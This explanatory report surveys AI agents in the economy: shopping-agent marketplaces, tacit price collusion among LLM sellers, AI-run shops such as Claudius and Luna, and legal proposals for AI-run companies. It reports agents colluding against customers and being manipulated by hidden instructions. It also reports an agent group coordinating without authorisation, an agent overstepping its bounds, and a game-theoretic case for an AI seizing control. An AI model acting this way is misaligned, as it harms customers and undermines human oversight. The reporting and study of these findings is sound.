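When the system showed each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest total gain possible. They did worse with an ordinary search. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list.

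Depending on the model, agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less. Businesses also tried to manipulate the shopping agents with fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but three weaker models often sent every payment to the businesses that used them.

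These models are a year or more old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The market also kept no record of past sales, so a restaurant that cheated one customer did not lose later ones. The agents therefore had no chance to develop reputations, which human traders have often used to deal with cheats.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025 the company interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained without checking with the employees, and one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

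Anthropic also ran parallel markets, in which no goods changed hands, and gave some participants a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. The participants were all Anthropic employees, so they may have been unusually forgiving. But those with the weaker model could read the terms of every deal and still did not notice that they were getting worse prices. The owner of a thousand automated companies would see far less of what her agents agreed to.

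Results are mixed in markets where many traders bid at once. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested agents in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. Groups of language models were worse than groups of humans at reaching the price that balances supply and demand. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' money in 12 joke cryptocurrencies for three weeks in early 2026. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. They kept trading with real money at a scale no laboratory has matched, but the coins produced nothing, and the users supplied the strategies as well as the money.

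### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Agents have been much better at coordinating against their customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices after every round and was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating, and the agents could not send messages. They still reached what economists call tacit collusion, with prices settling above the competitive level, which is the level at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price.

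Under one set of instructions, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. A second set included the statement that a lower price usually sells more, and prices ended up lower, though still above the competitive level. A company could therefore move its prices towards a cartel's by putting a harmless-looking sentence in the instructions.

The agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds, and some plans included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings and reran the simulation from that point. The agent then charged substantially more. It may have learned this caution from business writing, but nobody knows which part of its training was responsible, and customers pay the higher price whatever the cause. The researchers have since obtained similar results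 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

How firms set up their agents strongly affects the prices those agents charge. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher market, in which two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. In such a market, older pricing software usually ends up charging little more than cost. Language models that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and revised their plans only every 25 rounds gradually lowered their prices towards cost.

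Collusion also gets harder when the agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which similar agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 per cent when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7 per cent when some had better data. Adding competitors broke up the collusion, but pairing a large model with a small one did not, because one led and the other followed.

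Agents can also divide up a market. The 2024 paper *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* found that firms selling several products came to specialise in different ones without being told to. The purpose of this specialisation, however, was to avoid competing.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that such studies often have only two agents and a fixed set of moves, but their findings have some support from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That software was simpler than a language model. The owners kept control of their stations and presumably liked the result, but drivers lost influence because they could no longer get a lower price by switching to the rival station.

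### Faster than anyone can react

Simple programs have also produced results their owners did not want. When the two pricing programs drove up the price of the book on fly genetics, each round raised both sellers' prices by roughly 27 per cent, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. Either seller could have prevented this by setting a maximum price.

Automated share trading shows what can happen when far more money is involved. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) says that trading programs probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off American share prices in 15 minutes. It cites a finding that automated market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell, could take on less risk than traditional ones, so they could not absorb so many sales at once.

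People had time to notice that crash, but others are too quick for any trader to step in. In 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported more than 18,000 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. People can still control such a market, but only through rules set in advance, such as an automatic halt when prices fall too far.

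### Moltbook

The largest gathering of AI agents so far was Moltbook, a social network on which only agents could post. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion based on crustaceans, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted more than two million registered agents and described a society in which no human users took part.

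People turned out to be heavily involved. The security company Wiz discovered that about 17,000 human accounts controlled 1.5 million of the agents, and the site's flaws let anyone post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how many agents ran by themselves. The software behind them normally woke each agent on a regular schedule, every four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt one at any time. Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, therefore measured how regular each account's posts were:

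irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign that the agent ran by itself. About 55 per cent scored above 1, which suggested human prompting, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the episodes that had made Moltbook famous, and none began with an agent clearly acting alone.

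Timing is an imperfect clue, since a faulty internet connection could make an independent agent's timing irregular. A 44-hour outage provided another check, because the site reset every agent's login and each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. The irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were watching them closely.

The agents that did run on their own interacted little with one another. Nearly all comments were direct replies to a post, and no conversation followed them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued, and that a change in the platform's strict rules could alter their behaviour overnight. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reported that human operators got around the checks meant to keep people out and ran large spam campaigns. Moltbook did set off some economic activity when a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800 per cent, but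 human excitement drove the rise.

Agents can organise without people pushing them to. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated with one another in ways that nobody had authorised.

### Firms and markets made of agents

Economics textbooks describe people and firms that know what they want and choose consistently. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behave roughly like this, and often make the same mistakes as humans when they don't. But on problems of economic strategy, the best model of 2024 scored only 33 per cent better than guessing. Newer models have probably improved. AI agents differ more deeply from the textbook description in that developers shape their goals through training and cannot simply write them down, so nobody can be sure what an agent is pursuing.

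If agents did people's shopping, small errors in what the agents pursued would matter little if they were unrelated, because they would cancel out across millions of purchases. But copies of one agent make the same error. If most households used a shopping agent that took the first offer, prices would come to reflect that habit, and producers would learn less from them about what people wanted, even though households would still be spending their own money.

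Firms made of agents might grow much larger than human ones. Human companies stop growing partly because people are slow to share what they know and somebody has to check that they are working. Agents can share information almost instantly, and designers could in principle train them not to shirk. In one model that Hadfield and Koh describe, once it becomes cheap enough to run very different businesses together, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few giants. Such an economy would have less trade between companies, and more planning inside them, than Critch's production web. A government would have fewer companies to watch, though each would be harder to stand up to.

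Agents might also be able to make agreements that people can't. Two programs that can read each other's code can each check that the other will cooperate before committing, even if they will never meet again. The boards in Critch's story wanted to agree to keep supervising their programs but couldn't, and this kind of checking might make such an agreement possible, though it would be just as useful to a cartel.

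So far, agents have traded, rescued one another, exchanged favours and fixed prices, often within days and without instructions, but always using things that people supplied. They have also failed in as many ways. Zhang and Shang's agents lived on a starting grant and on puzzles somebody else had written, the town's extra money came from simulated tourists, and Anthropic's employees brought the snowboards. No experiment has required agents to produce the chips and electricity they run on, so none has tested whether they could keep an economy going alone.

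Hadfield and Koh summarise a theoretical model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Occasionally a mutant appears that copies itself faster than it should. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish the mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants spread until machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. Every stable outcome of the model ends this way. But as Hadfield and Koh describe it, the model relies on prices to keep the mutants out. People who still owned the machines, or made the laws, could also switch off those that produced only more machines, if they could find them.

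## How much business do AI agents run today?

AI agents already run a few small businesses with real customers and money. Most of these businesses have lost money, and people still do much of the work that keeps them open. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, set up the best-documented ones. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say they want to learn what agents can't yet handle, not build a chain of shops. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Petersson says failures are fine because they indicate how far off a fully automated organisation is.

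### A fridge in an office

In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office and let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run them as a shop. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic staff. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and also posed as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

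The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

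Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a list of what each item had cost. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its customers waited longer, but it could keep its promises. Better management doesn't explain all of the improvement, because many customers had also grown tired of pestering it for discounts.

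The companies also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent acting as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new boss tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a bad sign for plans to have one AI system supervise another. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

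People approved every purchase in this phase because Claudius could not pay suppliers. They also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when customers tricked the agents. One customer persuaded Claudius that the staff had elected a colleague, Mihir, as chief executive, and the organisers had to restore the real one. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later ran their own machine and talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

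### A shop and a café

For its next project, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The store, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. Luna, which also runs on Claude models, chose the books, candles and games, commissioned a mural, and hired staff after interviewing about 20 people by video call with its camera off.

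Reports of the shop's losses differ. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote in September that the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, a loss of $40,000. One writer may have confused the money lost with the money left, or the two may have counted different costs. Rent alone would have come to almost $40,000 by September.

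Luna's typical mistakes are forgetting things and giving in to requests. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

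Luna was still lenient after moving to a better model. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a morning in July when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

The staff unpack the stock, watch for shoplifters and often decide which of Luna's instructions to follow. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked somebody to pick it up. One clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay. The company also has software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts people when Luna breaks a rule.

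In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café since mid-April 2026. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made sales of $5,700. Some of the spending was on setup, and some was on 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs in a blog post, adds that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas now keep a "Hall of Shame" shelf of its purchases in view of customers.

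Andon Labs blames the repeat orders on Mona's limited working memory. Once an old order drops out of the text that the model can process at one time, Mona can no longer take that order into account when placing new ones.

The mistake with the eggs suggests that the AI managed worse than a person would, because a human manager would have known the café had no stove. It is harder to draw that conclusion from the losses, since many shops run by people lose money in their first months and Andon Labs didn't run a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

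In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering the software behind these businesses to other companies under the name Pion, as a research preview with a waiting list. The French article *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports the company's view that both the shop and the café improved as it installed newer models, but gives no profit figures.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs can test many more models in simulation with Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. When the test began in late 2024, every model failed. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime and declared its business metaphysically impossible.

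Later models do much better. The current version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five attempts. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000.

In a competitive version of the test, three models ran rival vending machines on the same busy street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. That is under a fifth of the human estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because competition lowers profits. The models started to coordinate their prices, as agents in other experiments have done. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold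 below it.

The simulation tests whether a model can stay focused on a business for a year, which early models could not do at all. The model has to manage stock, prices and suppliers, but it does not have to deal with employees who turn up late. Luna lost its attendance policy, which suggests that real shops are even harder to run.

### Success half the time

Other tests measure how well agents complete individual tasks. The research group METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and roughly three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. It reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks can't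 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

An employee who finished half of their assignments would not last long. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a simple rule, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task:

chance of success = 0.5^(length of task / time horizon)

The table applies this rule to an agent with a horizon of 16 hours.

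| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that the agent completes it |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 99 per cent |
| 1 hour | 96 per cent |
| 8 hours (a day) | 71 per cent |
| 40 hours (a week) | 18 per cent |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 0.1 per cent |

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimate that horizons now double about every four months. At that pace, starting from 16 hours in March 2026, an agent would have an even chance of completing a 2,000-hour task, equivalent to a working year, by about mid-2028, and a 99 per cent chance by about mid-2030. Both dates are extrapolations well beyond what METR can measure.

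Running a business also differs from doing one very long task. Most mistakes in a shop aren't fatal, and the café stayed open after its mistake with the eggs. Someone can correct a bad order the next day, so the table is too pessimistic in this respect. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, with a clear end and a way to score the result, and no customer is trying to cheat the agent. A shop has no such scoring, and the mistakes that threaten an unattended firm are the ones that nothing in the firm would detect. Luna's employee was late for months before anyone outside the shop intervened.

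The Remote Labor Index, which the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tested agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. That figure is now a year old, and later models are far more capable. It's still a reason not to infer too much from time horizons, because by METR's measure the best models of that autumn could already complete software tasks that take people a few hours about half the time.

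### Paying and being paid

An agent that runs a business has to pay for things, and payment companies have built several ways for it to do so. These methods differ mainly in what a person has to approve.

| Scheme | How the agent pays | What a person has to permit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | It presents digitally signed "mandates" that prove what its user authorised | Either the exact basket and price, or, for purchases made while the user is away, a set of conditions signed in advance |
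| x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched | A website replies to the agent's request with a price, and the agent sends digital dollars and asks again | Nothing for each purchase. Somebody has to put money in the agent's wallet and can limit what it spends |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay | It uses a digital token in place of the card number | The cardholder authorises the agent and sets limits on what it may buy |

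These schemes let people choose how much of a decision to hand over. A man who approves a basket with one blue coat for $120 has made the decision himself. If he signs an instruction to buy a winter coat for less than $150 when one goes on sale, the agent picks the maker, the shop and the day. He still controls how much he spends on coats, but coat makers now have to get his agent to choose their coats. With x402, the only human decision might be to top up the wallet once a month.

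The number of payments is a poor measure of how much business agents do. One person can run a thousand wallets that pay one another. In October 2025, the number of x402 payments soared because people used the system to buy PING, a new joke cryptocurrency. A surge like that tests the system's capacity and reflects speculation, but it is almost no help in judging whether agents were buying supplies for a firm.

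The Straits Times' *China's Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test* reports an estimate by the research firm WPIC Marketing + Technologies that about 5 per cent of purchases on Douyin, a Chinese video and shopping app, came through chatbot links in October 2026. The share was above 20 per cent for products that people think about more carefully, such as food supplements. Agents in some Chinese apps can also apply coupons, complete the purchase and schedule the delivery.

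A shopper who follows a chatbot's link has still chosen to buy, so chatbots decided at most 5 per cent of these purchases. But the links already affect sellers. A market analyst quoted in the same article warns that brands suffer when an assistant does the searching and leaves them out. Households that shop this way would still direct production with their money, but they would be choosing from a list that someone else's software made.

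The shopkeepers show that the means of payment is not what holds agents back. Mona could place orders itself and still bought the gloves, while Claudius eventually made money even though it had to ask a person before each purchase.

### Using AI and handing over decisions

The US Census Bureau's business survey found that 22 per cent of American firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. That figure could include both a dentist who asks a chatbot to improve a letter to patients and a retailer whose agent sets every price, so it doesn't show how many firms have handed an important part of running the company to AI.

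McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer to measuring delegation because it covers agents. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit did not rise. Companies may be adopting agents faster than they learn to profit from them, or giving them work that has little effect on profits. The survey records companies' use of agents but not what the agents may decide without human approval.

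Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, tried to measure the change worldwide. They define an agentic economy as one in which people share economic action with AI agents, robots and automatic rules for access and payment. They used public figures to calculate growth rates for AI investment and adoption, industrial robots, data centre electricity and predicted changes in jobs. They conclude that the preconditions for such an economy are already visible.

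Gondauri and Batiashvili's figures can't show how close the economic singularity is. A data centre uses the same electricity whether it is helping a manager write a report or replacing the manager, and most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer chose. Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that they don't directly measure full delegation to agents. They write that a stronger study would need firms' records of which tasks they had delegated, what the errors cost and how people overrode the machines, and that such data don't yet exist globally.

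The last of these would be the most useful. Two companies might both say that an agent sets their prices. If managers at one company change the agent's prices every week and managers at the other have not looked at them for a year, only the second company has given up the decision. No national survey measures this, so the figure could stay at 22 per cent even as managers gradually stopped checking what their agents decide.

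### AI research

AI developers have probably delegated more work to agents than any other large businesses. They make the agents, their staff know how to use them, and most of the work is software. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

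Anthropic rated its own work using its own models. Lenient grading would inflate the share, but it would less easily explain the rise if the same grader was used for both months. The figure could also rise because easy tasks became a larger part of the work, without Claude taking over anything difficult.

"Led" also has a limited meaning, since humans supervised Claude's work. Luna leads nearly all of the work at Andon Market under supervision, and people there still had to remind it of its own rules. Anthropic's figure would be better evidence about control if the company also published how often its researchers rejected or redirected Claude's work. If they rarely needed to, supervision might soon become a formality, like the board meetings that Critch expected companies to drop, but if they did so every day, the 26 per cent would mostly measure how much of the work Claude drafts first.

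Even so, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is much faster than any rise in the national surveys. It is also happening in the work that determines how capable the next AI agents that run shops will be.

### The five channels in late 2026

| Channel | How far people have delegated it | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Partly, mostly in software | Write programs, answer customers, order stock | Nearly all physical work, and much of the checking |
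| Management | Slightly | Run a few experimental shops from day to day, and lead about a quarter of one AI company's research by its own estimate | Set the goals, approve or reverse important decisions, and manage almost every other firm |
| Ownership | Hardly at all | Trade some people's money according to their instructions | Own the companies, put up the capital and bear the losses, as Andon Labs does at Andon Market |
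| Spending | Slightly | Recommend products, and pay for some of them within limits | Supply the money, set the limits and choose most purchases |
| Law | Not at all | Fill in forms, such as the café's application for outdoor tables | Make and enforce the rules, sign the leases and act as the legal employer |

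## Could law and policy keep an automated economy under human direction?

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, chooses the shop's stock but can't own any of it. Only legal persons can own property, and the law treats software as property. A battery company can own a mine because legislatures have made companies legal persons, but no major legal system has done the same for software.

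Programs make contracts, but always on behalf of someone else. In the United States, two programs can agree to a sale without any human knowing, and the sale binds whoever uses them. A court may still have to decide what knowledge to attribute to a program. In 2017 a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold digital currency on a Singapore exchange, Quoine, for about 250 times the market price, after a fault at the exchange had removed the normal offers. Quoine cancelled the sales as a mistake, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020 after considering what the programmer had known when he wrote the code. That test would be much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody writes out what such an agent will do.

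Under these rules, every dollar an agent earns belongs to a person or a company. So people remain the owners as long as every company's chain of ownership leads to a person.

### Companies with nobody in them

In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to remove that person. Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners are called members, and writes an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions. The founder then resigns, which leaves the program in control of a company that has no members but can still own property and sign contracts. The model statute that many states follow dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the agreement could override this. Other scholars disagree, and no court seems to have settled the question. According to The Next Web's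 *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, a 2023 paper in Science argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI system from running a company.

Courts have dealt with a related arrangement, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Its members pool money and vote through programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Wyoming and Tennessee let DAOs register as legal entities. When unregistered DAOs have broken the law, American judges have looked for people to hold responsible. In 2023 a federal court fined Ooki DAO more than $640,000 and ordered it to shut down. In another case that year, a judge let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that a DAO's voting members were partners, which would make them personally liable for its debts.

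A cryptocurrency wallet avoids company law. Anyone with the secret key can spend the money, and the network doesn't check whether the spender is human. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents use wallets to earn money and buy their own computing and electricity, without a person opening a bank account for them. Programs called smart contracts would replace courts by releasing payment once a condition is met. That could work when one agent pays another for a calculation that software can check, but software alone can't check whether a lorryload of batteries arrived undamaged.

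Agents have already traded through wallets, including thousands that bought and sold joke cryptocurrencies for their users. But a wallet gives an agent control of money without legal title to it, so the agent can't sue if a thief copies the key. Companies that issue digital dollars can also freeze them, and whoever owns the agent's server can switch the agent off.

### Nine states against, one in favour

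US state legislatures have begun to rule out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed laws against it, starting with Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's legislature sent one to the governor in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

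Most sponsors want to stop companies blaming their software for harm. Cody Maynard, who proposed the Oklahoma bill, gave the example of a self-driving car crash and said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Buczek (2026) reports that a Kentucky lawmaker wants a similar rule for crimes that people commit with AI.

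The bills differ in how much they would protect human direction. Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", but this would not obviously prevent a later law from creating companies that AI runs. Ohio's bill goes further by barring AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). A Missouri bill would also bar them from serving as company managers or directors, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm they cause (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026). Even with these restrictions, a human director could sign whatever an AI system recommended.

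The Regulatory Review's essay objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or requires legislators to reconsider it as the science of AI minds develops. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

Delaware, where about two thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated, may do the opposite. A draft General Assembly bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage. The company would need no directors or employees, and it could own property and sue in its own name. Its single owner would be a person or an ordinary Delaware company. Anyone joining the trial program would have to be able to shut the agent down. Courts would presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and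 intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would foresee.

The draft would bar AICs from owning other AICs. This would prevent the simplest kind of closed loop, in which automated companies own one another and no person owns any of them. The ban would also have to cover indirect ownership to work, because otherwise an AIC could buy an ordinary company and use it to own another AIC.

Delaware's secretary of state and the head of an AI company, Norm AI, presented the plan in Fortune (2026). They argue that AI-run business is coming anyway, and that a registered company gives courts "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Critics see the plan as a way to escape responsibility, since the owner would not have to pay the company's debts unless they had left it short of capital or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026),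 an article by the law firm Fasken, relays the objection that an AI manager, unlike a human director, has no job, reputation or freedom to lose.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that one owner could have thousands of AI companies, because they would cost almost nothing to create (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). If a woman puts $10 million into one company and it causes $5 million of damage, the victims can recover all $5 million. If she divides the money equally among 1,000 companies and one of them causes the same damage, the victims get $10,000 and she keeps the rest.

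The companies might also all run on the same model. A fault in that model could make all 1,000 cause damage at once, leaving $10 million to cover claims of $5 billion. Insurers normally rely on disasters being unrelated, so that many customers' premiums can pay for a few customers' losses. Zucca concludes that safety would depend mainly on the model's developer, who currently bears only a small part of the cost of such faults.

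### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law can't govern AI agents until it can tell them apart. In its example, a person asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI comes to the person's door because one of these agents used a defence contractor's network. Nobody can tell which agent did it, and some of them no longer exist.

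Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered company that AI systems run and named humans own. It would have a digital certificate, and any action carrying the certificate would legally be the company's own. The AI manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and investigators could trace each permission back to the company and its owners. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested. The proposal would eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that do significant business, and penalise firms that deal with unregistered agents.

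They expect liability to influence the AI managers as well as the owners. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If its A-corp has to pay damages, the agent has less of both, so even an agent whose goals don't include obeying the law has a reason to obey it. A-corps whose agents worked against one another would waste their resources and fail, so the surviving companies would be those that pursued a coherent set of goals.

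However, those goals may differ from the owners' goals. An A-corp that consistently pursued something its owners didn't want could survive as well as any other, at least until they noticed. The threat of damages also works only if the AI manager expects to keep some of the company's money, and the owner can take it all as a dividend and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay their AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own purposes. A more secure salary would make liability a better deterrent but give the owner less control.

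The proposal could therefore speed up gradual disempowerment, as successful A-corps accumulated a large share of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that they think AI will take over much of the economy whether or not A-corps exist, and that without them the profits might go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. People would still have the vote, and could ban AI from critical industries or let an A-corp grow only once it had a record of good behaviour.

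That is a reasonable answer about income, but it depends on governments staying responsive to voters, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If they are right, voters would be losing influence over government while A-corps were becoming more powerful.

### Should AI systems own property themselves?

Salib and Goldstein had gone further in a 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that if a capable AI system has goals its makers dislike, each side has reason to strike first, because the makers want to switch the AI off and the AI gains nothing by waiting. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would give the AI something to lose. The AI and people could then each get part of what they wanted by trading.

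Suppose that an AI system has a 20 per cent chance of seizing control if it tries, and that it would gain 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The attempt has an expected value of 20. If the system can own nothing and expects its makers to delete it, not trying is worth zero, so it does better by trying. If it can get 30 from peaceful trade, it does better by trading.

But trade may stop deterring the system as it gets richer. If its property raises its chance of success to 40 per cent, the attempt is worth 40, which is more than the 30 it gets from trade. People would also need to keep offering something worth 30, though Ricardo's cook ended up earning less than two meals a day. The argument therefore works best for a period in which AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people.

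In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose almost any rights for AI, including rights for a company with only machines in it, because they see such rights as a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They want the law to require that AI systems be registered, stay under human control, and make decisions that people can read in court. A-corps would also be registered and have named human owners, so the dispute is mainly about whether an AI system may run the company.

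### Walls between markets

Laws could also limit how closely AI agents' dealings are connected to the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, classifies markets of AI agents in two ways. A market is intentional if people designed it, or emergent if it grew up as companies adopted agents. It is also more or less permeable, depending on how freely money, goods and shocks pass between it and the human economy.

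| | Permeable | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents simply join existing markets. A crash among them can spread to households before anyone reacts | Agents and people happen to find it hard to pay one another. A crash stays inside until someone makes payment easier |
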